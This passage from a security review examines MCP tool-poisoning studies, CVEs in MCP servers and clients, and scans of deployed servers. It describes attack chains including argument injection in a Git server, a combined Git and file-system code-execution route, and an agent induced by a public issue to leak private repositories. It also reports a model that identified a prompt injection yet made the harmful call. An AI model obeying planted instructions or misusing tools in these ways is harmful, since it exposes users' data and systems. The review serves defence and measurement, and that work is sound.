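The number of trials was misleading too. The models always gave the same answer to the same input, so the 10,200 trials amounted to 180 different requests, including the 70 relabelled trials. In 84 of the 180, the output was too malformed to score, and counting those as successful resistance would have made the models look far safer than the evidence showed. Three transfers are too few to estimate a rate, but the audit does show that a carefully documented, perfectly repeatable experiment can still measure the wrong thing.

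A poisoned tool description does harm only if it reaches the model, the model issues a call, the software runs that call, and the data arrives somewhere it shouldn't. Studies differ in how far through these stages they track an attack.

| Study | An attack succeeds when | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (MCPTox) | The model issues a call that would do the harmful action | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
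| Li and colleagues (MCP-ITP) | The model calls the tool the attacker chose | 7.4% to 84.2%, depending on the model |
| Rostamzadeh and colleagues (TrustShiftProbe) | The final answer adopts what the dishonest server supplied | 69.5% on average |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | A harmful call runs or a request reaches the attacker | 22.9%, including 2.8% with verified theft |

Claude Opus 4.8's rate is 70.9 per cent in TrustShiftProbe and 1.5 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. The two results are compatible, because a model can refuse to send a secret to a stranger and still accept a false share price. The studies also used different models, scenarios and servers, so the difference between MCPTox's 36.5 per cent and the later 22.9 per cent doesn't show that agents became safer.

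Han proposes reporting four outcomes instead of one: the model refuses, it delivers part of the malicious content, the agent's software intercepts the action, or the attack gets through. A company needs to distinguish refusals from interceptions because, if the model complies and only a permission check stops the attack, loosening that check will let the attack through. Attacks can also do partial damage even when few of them fully succeed. When a task required the malicious tool, Han's warning label greatly reduced the number of attacks that got through, but 76.1 per cent of trials still involved what Han calls local leakage.

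### Whether more capable models are easier to poison

Wang and colleagues concluded from MCPTox that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. This is plausible for weak models, since a model that follows the user's instructions poorly will also follow an attacker's poorly. GPT-3.5-turbo complied in 14.9 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 61.8 per cent.

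The detailed evidence comes from one model family, Qwen3. Letting the model reason before it answered raised the attacks' success rate at every size, by 22 to 35 percentage points, and Li and colleagues found the same effect with their automated attacks. Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning switched on, the success rates were 41.8 per cent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1 for 14 billion, 58.5 for 32 billion and 50.6 for 235 billion.

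In the 2026 results, newer models were less vulnerable at Anthropic but more vulnerable at Mistral. Shaikh and Montaruli found the lowest attack success rates in Anthropic's newest models, with 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 1.5 for Opus 4.8 and 1.9 for Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5 for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas refusals had been very rare in MCPTox. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6 per cent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 per cent for its successor. Amazon Nova Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 49.7 per cent. The researchers think that each company's investment in safety training matters more than a model's size or age, which fits these figures, although they could not observe the training.

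In four of the ten cases where Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Some of the low rates may reflect difficulty calling tools rather than resistance to the attack. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9 per cent, but reached only 3.6 per cent here, with exactly the same rate in all nine of the similar set-ups. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models completed the same tasks without poisoning. If DeepSeek-R1 rarely managed to call a tool through their software, its rate would be low even if it did not resist the attack. This explanation is less likely for Opus 4.8, given its explicit refusals.

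All 45 scenarios also build on published techniques, so the newest models may have encountered similar attacks in training, which could have improved their results. Every model faced the same wording. Li and colleagues' program, which rewrites a description until the attack works, has been tried only on older models. Two of 465 valid combinations succeeded against Claude Fable 5. When the researchers repeated the experiment, 93.5 per cent of all combinations gave the same verdict, so an attacker who finds a wording that works can probably use it again.

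## Vulnerability reports on harmful input sent from the model to the tool

A harmless server can be attacked through the model, because the arguments in a tool call may contain an attacker's text. Suppose the developer at the pump company asks the assistant to look into a customer's bug report that suggests comparing two versions of the code. The model copies the version names from the report into its call to the repository server. The request is well formed and comes from an authorised client, so the server cannot tell that a stranger chose the names. The server is safe only if it checks every argument as carefully as it would check text typed by a stranger.

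Most of the evidence that servers fail to do this comes from vulnerability reports, in which a researcher tells a product's maintainers about a flaw. The flaw usually gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score of up to 10.

### Three flaws in a Git server

Most developers use Git to record versions of their code, and Anthropic published an official MCP server for it as a reference for others. In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the security company Cyata reports that it found three flaws in this server in 2025.

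One reported vulnerability was a path traversal flaw, which lets a caller reach files outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. Whoever installed the server could restrict it to one repository, but the server never checked the repository named in each tool call against that restriction, so a model could open any repository on the machine. The repaired server resolves both paths to their real locations before comparing them, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). This matters because a shortcut inside the permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

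The server also had a tool for creating repositories, which accepted any folder. An attacker could have the model turn a folder of login keys into a repository and then read the keys with the server's ordinary tools. This would put the keys in the model's context, but the attacker would need another tool to get them out. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records that Anthropic removed the repository-creation tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories.

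The remaining flaw was an argument injection. The tool for comparing versions passed the model's text straight to Git. Like most command-line programs, Git treats text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the output to a file. An attacker who supplied that option in place of a version name could overwrite any file the server had permission to change, usually leaving it empty. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest name a real version.

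*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes this last flaw as letting attackers run shell commands directly. Cyata and the official record describe only overwritten files. The difference affects the remedy, because the usual advice against command injection, to start programs without a shell, would not have helped here. Git itself interprets the hyphen.

### Why a second server made the flaws worse

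Cyata's researchers wanted to run commands of their own, and the Git server alone did not let them. Git can run a program on each file that a developer adds to a repository, if the repository's configuration names one. The Git server had no tool for writing that configuration, but Anthropic's file-system server did. The attack combined them:

1. The model uses the Git server to create a repository in a folder where the file-system server may write.
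2. It uses the file-system server to write a configuration that names the attacker's program, and the program itself.
3. It uses the Git server to add a file, and Git runs the program.

The attack did not require a flaw in the file-system server, which is designed to write files, so a company that reviewed the two servers separately could have missed the danger. Many programming applications can also write files without a separate server. Cyata reports that most installations had at least one of these two ways to write files, although some applications have since restricted them.

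These attacks depend on a model following planted instructions, and Cyata did not measure how often one would. Its statement that the flaws work on any configuration is correct for overwriting files but not for running code, which requires a way to write files.

Anthropic took almost six months to repair the flaws Cyata reported. It classified Cyata's report of 24 June 2025 as merely informative the next day. It reopened the report in July, after Cyata sent the argument injection and the combined attack, accepted it in September and published the last fixes on 17 December. The official records list 2025.12.17 as the repaired version, but Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) list 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice.

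### Requests to internal addresses

Many tools fetch a web page or call another service at an address that the model supplies. In a server-side request forgery, an attacker chooses the address so that the server contacts something the attacker can't reach directly. The pump company's firewall blocks outsiders from its internal accounts system, but it may well let the company's own MCP server through. Rented cloud machines often have an internal address that gives the machine's credentials to any program running on the machine.

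Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed flaws of this type in their MCP servers. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws, which were separate mistakes in separate programs.

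NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that Google's server, which connects models to databases, cleaned the text it received but did not control redirects. A website can answer a request by sending the caller to another address, so a server that checks only the first address will follow a redirect to an internal one. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden address ranges, and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker makes a domain name point to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later.

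JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, but only one checked the address against a list of approved sites. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

In May 2026 Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code in common would all produce it. The five fixes partly support this, since they show that competent organisations make the mistake independently. But a researcher who looks for one kind of flaw in enough programs will find some examples, and five cases are not enough to estimate how common the flaw is without knowing how many servers he examined.

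The Model Context Protocol's security guidance covers the reverse of this attack, in which a malicious server gives the client an internal address during login. The defences it recommends would also suit servers, and include blocking private addresses, checking every redirect, and sending outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. The guidance advises developers not to write their own address checks, because an attacker can write an address in unusual forms that those checks may miss.

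### A testing tool that ran commands for web pages

In CVE-2025-49596, the harmful input came from a web page, not a model. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a small program on the same machine that starts MCP servers when it receives a request from the page. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check where requests came from. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) showed that if a developer opened a malicious web page while Inspector was running, a script on that page could send the proxy a command, which the proxy would run with the developer's rights.

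A browser runs scripts from every site a developer visits, and those scripts may be able to reach services on the developer's machine, although developers tend to assume that only local programs can. Some browsers also mishandled the address 0.0.0.0, which let public pages reach local services. The repaired proxy creates a secret token for each session, requires it with requests, and refuses requests from unknown websites. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, also found copies of Inspector that anyone could reach over the internet, which an attacker could have used without waiting for a developer to open a page.

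### The dispute over starting local servers

Inspector's proxy could run commands because MCP starts any local server by running a command. The host takes the command from its configuration, runs it, and exchanges messages with the resulting program through its standard input and output (stdio). MCP's software development kits (SDKs) include a function for this.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this function a critical, systemic vulnerability. The function runs any command it receives before checking whether the command starts an MCP server. If the command does something else, such as deleting a folder, the function returns an error only after the folder has been deleted.

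This does no harm if a developer wrote the command into the program. The danger arises when a product lets other people fill it in, and OX Security found several that did:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could reach it add a local server without logging in. The researchers found 915 copies on the public internet.
- Letta, an online service for building agents, offered its users only remote servers on screen. Its software also accepted local ones, so a user who altered the request could run commands on Letta's machines.
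- Flowise permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs had an option for running another command, and the researchers used it to get through in a single step.
- Windsurf, a programming application, let its model edit the file that lists MCP servers. Text on a malicious website led the model to add an entry, and Windsurf ran the new command at once.

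Of these, only the Windsurf attack passed through a model. OX Security says it needed no user interaction, although the victim first had to visit the site and copy a prompt from it.

Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX Security that the behaviour was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author offers a competing product. According to OX Security, Anthropic also said that developers were responsible for sanitising the input. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a further statement in which Anthropic said the report did not describe a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that use the function,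 gave a similar answer about responsibility.

The argument about permission works for some of the cases. When a programming application asks its user to approve a change to the list of servers, the user can refuse. Before the dispute, Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, already required applications with one-click installation to show the whole command and wait for approval, while admitting that users may approve a malicious one. But the argument does not cover LangFlow or Letta, where the attacker supplied the command to somebody else's machine and the owner was never asked to approve it.

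Anthropic's stronger argument is that a function for starting programs has to start programs. The Model Context Protocol's security policy points out that a malicious server can run any code once somebody has started it, and that stdio is not a sandbox. ARMO, another security vendor, adds that many developer tools have run commands from configuration files for years. These points show that the function is not a flaw by itself, but not that it is a good default for developers who may not realise what they are exposing.

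OX Security has the better evidence on that point. Its researchers ran commands on six live services and list ten affected products, three of which had a fix when the list was published. If this many teams misuse a function in the same way, a warning in the function itself would probably prevent some of the mistakes. OX Security suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the function accepted arbitrary commands. Anthropic instead revised its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

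OX Security also proposed building a list of permitted commands into the SDKs. This is less convincing, because Flowise had such a list and the researchers bypassed it. A list of complete commands, with every argument fixed in advance, would be much harder to evade, but it would also stop users from adding servers the developer had not foreseen, which is the feature these products offered.

OX Security reports "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances and more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The 200,000 figure is weak evidence of the actual danger, because an installation is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command, and neither number measures how many installations meet that condition. The 150 million downloads in the same report include every program that uses the SDKs safely.

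### Misuse that needs no bug

**Tool misuse** occurs when a model calls a legitimate tool with harmful arguments or for a purpose the user did not intend. It can happen even when every server works as its developers designed it.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with GitHub's official MCP server. The user had a public repository and several private ones, and the agent's token gave access to all of them. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers filed one asking for more information about the author. When the user told the agent to look at the open issues, it read this one, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a publicly visible pull request (a proposed change). The pull request included the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

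Every argument in these calls was well formed. The agent named real repositories that its token allowed it to read and submitted ordinary text to one it could write to. Invariant Labs first calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server and later says, more accurately, that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison attributes the problem to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

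The application, Claude Desktop, asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read the public issue could not then open a private repository, even if the issue told it to. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as copying a repair from one repository to another, and it does not cover data that arrives through a different server, such as a mail server.

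Invariant Labs concluded that the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. The design does expose all such agents, but the demonstration used only one model, Claude 4 Opus, and did not produce a success rate.

### Private data in ordinary arguments

A model can leak private data in a tool call's arguments even when there is no attacker. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant whether a competitor sells a certain seal for less. The model could search the web for the seal alone, but its context also contains the customer's name and the price the company charges. If it adds these to make the search more precise, the search company receives both. The model has used an appropriate tool for the request, and the clerk sees only a useful answer.

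A tool's design limits how much data can leak this way. A field that accepts only an eight-digit order number can hold very little, while a free-text field called "details" can hold a customer's whole record. Narrow fields also make argument injection harder, since an order number cannot begin with a hyphen. Narrow fields do not suit a search engine or a mail server, whose arguments have to be free text.

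He and colleagues advise operators to log every tool call with its full arguments, so that they can spot attacks and reconstruct them later. This is sensible, but the log will contain a copy of everything that leaked, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

### Poisoned text in shared records

The arguments an agent passes to a tool may also end up in a record that other agents read. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent wrote private information into a pull request. It could as easily have written instructions, which the next agent to review the pull request would have read.

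If a clerk's AI assistant copies an instruction from a customer's email into the customer's record, the instruction is stored in the company's database under the assistant's name, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it. Telling an agent in the accounts department to ignore outside mail would not help, because that agent reads the instruction in the record and never sees the email.

Such text can also spread. If agents read a poisoned note *n* times and copy it into another record with probability *p* each time, each note produces an average of *n* × *p* new ones. To use invented numbers, 20 readings and a 2 per cent probability give an average of 0.4, and the text soon stops spreading. At 10 per cent the average is 2, and the fifth round of copying alone produces 32 new notes. The demonstration by Invariant Labs showed only that an agent can write harmful text where others will read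 it.

The company can reduce the risk by storing each piece of text with its origin, so that a summary of a customer's email is still treated as the customer's words. It can also have agents fill in fixed fields, such as a refund amount, wherever free text isn't necessary. After an attack, it would need the log of tool calls to find every copy of the harmful text, because restoring one record doesn't remove the copies in others.

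### Causes and fixes in 24 records

He and colleagues built a dataset of MCP vulnerabilities by searching CVE for records that mentioned MCP between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, some of them unrelated because the abbreviation also stands for things like chip packaging. Removing unrelated, duplicate and incomplete records left 24. Counting their labels by type and by component gives the following distribution.

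| Type of flaw | In servers | In clients and SDKs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Other remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unauthorised access | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 4 |

He and colleagues write that servers mostly suffer from injection and path flaws, while clients and SDKs tend to have problems with access and authentication. But they themselves label eight of the 13 flaws in clients and SDKs as command injection or other code execution, so a company that examines only its servers would miss much of the danger. For instance, Orval generates MCP code from descriptions of web services, and a malicious description could run commands on the developer's machine.

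Insufficient input checking contributed to 18 of the 24 flaws, weak access control to four and gaps in the protocol to three. Two flaws had two causes, and one fitted none of these categories. He and colleagues blame the concentration of old, well-known flaws on missing security requirements in the MCP specification, but the three flaws involving protocol gaps are weak support for that. The specification already requires servers to validate their inputs, and even Anthropic did not always do so in its Git server.

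He and colleagues describe the fixes for six cases. Four fixes improved how the software checks or escapes text. One made an application ask for confirmation before a link could install a new server, and one turned on protection against DNS rebinding in the TypeScript SDK. A fix to an SDK can reach many products, but only after each product's developers update their copy. They relied on the vendors' descriptions and did not test whether the fixes worked. For another flaw in the TypeScript SDK, they list version 1.25.1 as both vulnerable and fixed.

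### Severity and actual exploitation

The dataset rates 21 of the 24 flaws (87.5 per cent) as high or critical, but this share depends heavily on the scoring. It rates all three Git flaws as critical, which normally means a score of 9 or more. The Hacker News gives two of them scores of 8.1 and 7.1 (high) on version 3 of the severity scale, and between 6 and 6.5 (medium) on version 4. INCIBE lists the third as medium too. If all three are counted as medium, the share falls to 75 per cent.

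A severity score estimates how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. The MCP Inspector flaw scored 9.4, but Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-49596* lists an EPSS value of 0.00235 for it. This is a statistical forecast of about a one in 400 chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Google's request-forgery flaw scored 8.0, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-14540* lists its exploit maturity as "unreported", meaning that the scorer knew of no published exploit or attempted attack.

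The lack of reported exploitation is weak evidence of safety, because a forged request or an overwritten file looks much like normal activity in a log that records only which tools ran. The number of reported flaws is also hard to interpret. The dataset omits the Inspector flaw, which He and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, and contains no cases of request forgery. It also cannot show a trend, since 20 of the 24 records give only the year of disclosure. Even a complete catalogue would contain only flaws that somebody had looked for, found and made public, and researchers look hardest at well-known products. The Git server probably appears three times because Cyata's researchers chose to read its code.

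## Large-scale scans of deployed MCP servers

To estimate how likely the next server it installs is to have a flaw, the pump company needs a count from thousands of servers, including obscure ones, not just a catalogue of reported flaws. Several teams made such counts in 2025 and 2026. Their headline figures for insecure servers range from about 4 per cent to nearly 97 per cent, mostly because they examined different servers and counted different things.

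### Three ways to examine servers

Many teams examine source code with a scanner, a program that searches for patterns that often accompany a flaw. A scanner can check thousands of published servers in a few days, including those that run only on a user's own machine. But published code does not show whether anyone uses the server, or with what settings.

Other studies use the records in a registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. A record gives a server's name, version and address, and successive records show how the server has changed. The records contain only what the publisher declared.

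Researchers can also contact live servers. They send the protocol's opening message to internet addresses, note which ones respond as MCP servers, and check whether those servers require a login. This shows how deployed servers are configured, but researchers cannot ethically test a stranger's server as thoroughly as an attacker would.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built a system to run published server code themselves, so that they could observe servers in operation without touching anyone else's. They collected 64,611 different servers and could run more than half of them. Existing scanners flagged 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often disagreed with each other. AppSec Santa found a similar problem on a small scale when a Cisco scanner flagged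 10 of 33 servers, but many of the flags were for intended behaviour.

### A census of the public registry

*Same Name, Different Server*, by Kraishan (2026) of Texas Tech University, is the most informative source-code scan. Kraishan downloaded the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, when it had 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. About four fifths of the servers linked to code on GitHub, but some of the links were dead, which left 14,353 servers to scan. Kraishan excluded the rest from the percentages instead of assuming they were safe.

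The scanner looked for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. It flagged at least one weakness in 15.2 per cent of the servers and a high-severity one in 11.1 per cent.

Kraishan then measured how often the scanner was right, which few other studies have done. For each of the seven classes with any findings, Kraishan judged 42 of them by hand. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's precision for that class, and it allows a simple correction:

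corrected share = share of servers flagged × precision

The largest class of findings was servers open to the network without authentication. The scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers, or 9.57 per cent. Of the 42 findings checked by hand, 30 were real, a precision of 0.71. Correcting for false positives gives a share of 9.57 × 0.71, or about 6.8 per cent.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
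|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Relies on other software without fixing its version | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches any address it receives | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Takes broader access than it needs | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of keys and passwords | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
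| Passes the caller's token to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Poisoned tool description | 0 | 0% | Not measured | Not calculated |

Only seven of the 42 command injection findings were real. A pattern can find code that starts another program with variable text, but the code is dangerous only if an outsider can influence that text, and the scanner cannot trace where the text came from. At that rate, about 25 of the 152 flagged servers have the problem. After correction, servers that pass on a caller's token are three times as common as servers with command injection, although a company going by the raw counts would worry more about command injection.

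Other published figures are larger. Practical DevSecOps, for example, repeats a claim by the security company Equixly that 43 per cent of the servers it tested were vulnerable to command injection. Readers cannot usefully compare that number with Kraishan's 0.18 per cent unless they know which servers Equixly tested and how many of its findings were real.

The corrected shares for the high-severity classes add up to roughly 7.6 per cent: 6.83 for open servers, 0.54 for passed-on tokens and 0.18 for command injection. Open servers make up nine tenths of that total. Adding the shares is reasonable because servers rarely had more than one kind of weakness.

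### What the correction leaves out

Kraishan treats the corrected shares as lower bounds, because the correction removes false alarms but does not account for flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and found real flaws in two of them. Kraishan describes this miss rate of 1.7 per cent as small, but the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, it missed flaws in about 4,000 files, which is not far short of the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few to rely on, but both involved a passed-on token, so this weakness may be much more common than the table indicates.

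The hand-checking also depended on one person's judgement, and Kraishan counted undecidable cases as false alarms.

In this census, a server is "open" if its code contains a risky setting. The code may accept connections from any network the machine is on, turn authentication off, or let any website's scripts read the server's answers. Kraishan did not contact any servers, so some of the code counted as open may be running safely behind a firewall. The risky settings often come from templates that developers copy, and Kraishan recommends that these templates accept connections only from the same machine by default.

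Popularity is a poor guide to a server's safety. The scanner found high-severity weaknesses in 7.5 per cent of the most popular tenth of servers, ranked by GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), and in 18.6 per cent of the second least popular tenth, but the rate rose and fell irregularly in between. Servers with more code had more findings, partly because more code creates more chances for both real detections and false alarms.

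### Using a language model as the scanner

Scanners that use language models can read code more flexibly than those that match fixed patterns, but they also raise many false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used a system built on Google's Gemini to examine more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories for the security company Trend Micro. The system reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass to remove obvious mistakes left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers then checked those 438 by hand and confirmed 93, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,287 sampled.

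From this they estimate that about 770 repositories, 4 per cent of the total, contain an exploitable flaw. The calculation wrongly applies 4.1 per cent, which is a share of reports, to the number of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 flaws. Some repositories have several, so fewer than 610 would be affected, or at most about 3 per cent. The true number could still be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 reports that Claude discarded.

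Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication as a vulnerability because most MCP servers are known to lack it, so their 4 per cent and Kraishan's 7.6 per cent measure almost entirely different things. The 93 confirmed flaws came from only about a seventh of the reports, but they are nearly four times as many as the 24 that He and colleagues found in the public CVE catalogue up to February 2026. Most flaws in MCP servers therefore probably never get a CVE number.

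### How common poisoned descriptions are

Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions. Yet articles on MCP security often state that 5.5 per cent of servers are poisoned, which would be nearly 800 servers in the census.

The 5.5 per cent figure comes from Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and removed those with fewer than ten stars, leaving 583. A general code checker found vulnerabilities in 42 of these, or 7.2 per cent. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials, such as keys for paid AI services that anyone could copy from the code.

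The researchers looked for poisoning with mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs. It reads the descriptions from a running server, so they had to install each server and supply it with working credentials. They therefore took a random sample of 83 servers and managed to scan 73. The scanner flagged four of the 73 (5.5 per cent).

With four cases out of 73, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 13 per cent. Hasan and colleagues call the cases "potential" tool poisoning and don't report checking whether the four descriptions were malicious. Practical DevSecOps later gave the result as a share of 1,899 servers instead of 73, and Polygraf AI's *Tool Poisoning Attacks* reported "confirmed" poisoning in 5.5 per cent of all public servers. The first mistake is easy to make from Hasan and colleagues' abstract, which gives the percentage straight after mentioning the 1,899 servers.

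Kraishan's finding of zero poisoned descriptions is stronger evidence, but weaker than it looks. Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027 per cent of servers could have a description the scanner would recognise as poisoned, but this assumes that the scanner checked all 14,353. It extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If only those count, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.09 per cent, still far below 2 per cent.

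The two studies also covered different kinds of servers. Hasan and colleagues required at least ten stars, which would have excluded most servers in the census, where the median was one star. Kraishan's scanner looked for wording similar to that in published demonstrations, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user. It would probably have missed a description that an attacker had rewritten to evade scanners.

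Other counts are mostly low too. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Five of the 18 appear innocent, because their developers only told the model to use another tool, for instance to clear an email from the inbox after dealing with it. Northecho scanned 1,139 servers and advises companies to worry about missing authentication before tool poisoning.

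*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) is the exception, listing 47 of 414 live servers (11 per cent) under tool poisoning. That category also includes servers whose list of tools changed between two requests, which can happen for harmless reasons, and Padilla has not yet measured how many of the scanner's warnings are correct. Together, the scans suggest that openly poisoned descriptions are rare in public directories. They do not measure how common disguised ones are, or how often servers poison their results.

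### Servers that change after publication

A scan records a server as it was on one day. To see how much servers change, Kraishan compared successive registry records for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or address. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review at installation may soon be out of date.

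Kraishan classes a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6 per cent had silent changes. Such a change can be harmless, because any rewording of the description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had reworded descriptions.

Changes of address matter more. In the registry, 370 servers kept the same name but moved their endpoint, the address to which clients send requests, to a different host. If the currency converter did this, an assistant that looked up the address again would start sending the clerk's requests to another machine, and nobody would tell her. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 were routine moves to a new hosting company. But the registry record would look the same if a criminal had taken over the converter, so neither the registry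 nor the assistant could detect the takeover.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity weakness. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development, and does not claim that one causes the other. Frequent changes might therefore serve as a warning sign that anyone can see in the registry without reading the code.

The registry's records contain short summaries of whole servers but have no field for tool descriptions, so they cannot show when a tool's description changes. The model reads the descriptions supplied by the server itself, and the operator of a remote server can rewrite them without publishing a new version. The rug pull that Invariant Labs demonstrated with WhatsApp would not appear in any of the 72,606 records. Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions for every version so that clients can compare them.

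To detect such changes from outside, researchers would have to repeatedly query the same servers for their tools. Padilla queried each server twice, but in some cases the queries were 30 seconds apart and would detect only changes made within that time.

### A malicious server in real use

At least one rug pull has affected real users. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recount that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, went through fifteen clean versions before it began stealing messages. The backdoor was discovered in September 2025. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* lists the case among attacks through npm and PyPI, the public collections of JavaScript and Python software.

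None of the scans described here would reliably have caught it. A review of any of the first fifteen versions would have found nothing wrong. A mail server's own code can also copy messages without giving the model any instructions, so its tool descriptions can stay harmless. Kraishan's eight classes cover mistakes and poisoned descriptions, but not a program that quietly sends its users' data to its maker. The absence of poisoned descriptions in the census is therefore no evidence that the registry is free of malicious servers.

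A company that always fetched the newest version would have received the backdoor automatically, while one that had pinned the version it was using would have kept a clean copy until somebody chose to update. Kraishan's scanner rates unpinned software as a low-severity weakness, which seems too lenient given this case.

### Servers that answer on the internet

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 possible MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. When sent the protocol's opening message, 7,973 replied as MCP servers. Of those 7,973, 40.55 per cent had no authentication, 29 per cent used a fixed key or token, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth, the login standard that MCP adopted in 2025.

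The researchers looked more closely at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth login process of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Of these servers, 96.6 per cent had problems with Dynamic Client Registration, which lets clients register themselves and which MCP has since deprecated. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

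But the 119 servers were not typical. The researchers considered only servers that offered this kind of registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers did. They also left out 316 servers that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls, and those may well be the best protected.

Padilla, an independent researcher, went further and tested what the servers' tools would do. In four rounds in July 2026, Padilla found 640 live servers and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8 per cent) had no OAuth layer. The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports to the servers' developers, and 19 of these reports are public. One document search tool pasted the search text into a database query, which allowed SQL injection. Padilla confirmed the flaw from the size of the reply, without reading its contents.

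The evidence for another case is weaker. Padilla asked a server to fetch the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for another address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but does not show that it got an answer, let alone credentials.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and required no credentials. One server can offer many such tools, so Padilla's severity ratings give a better idea of how many servers were exposed. In the largest round, 41 of 464 servers, about 9 per cent, received the top rating, which Padilla equates with open access to a shell. Anyone who finds the address of such a server can run commands on it without exploiting a flaw or going through a language model.

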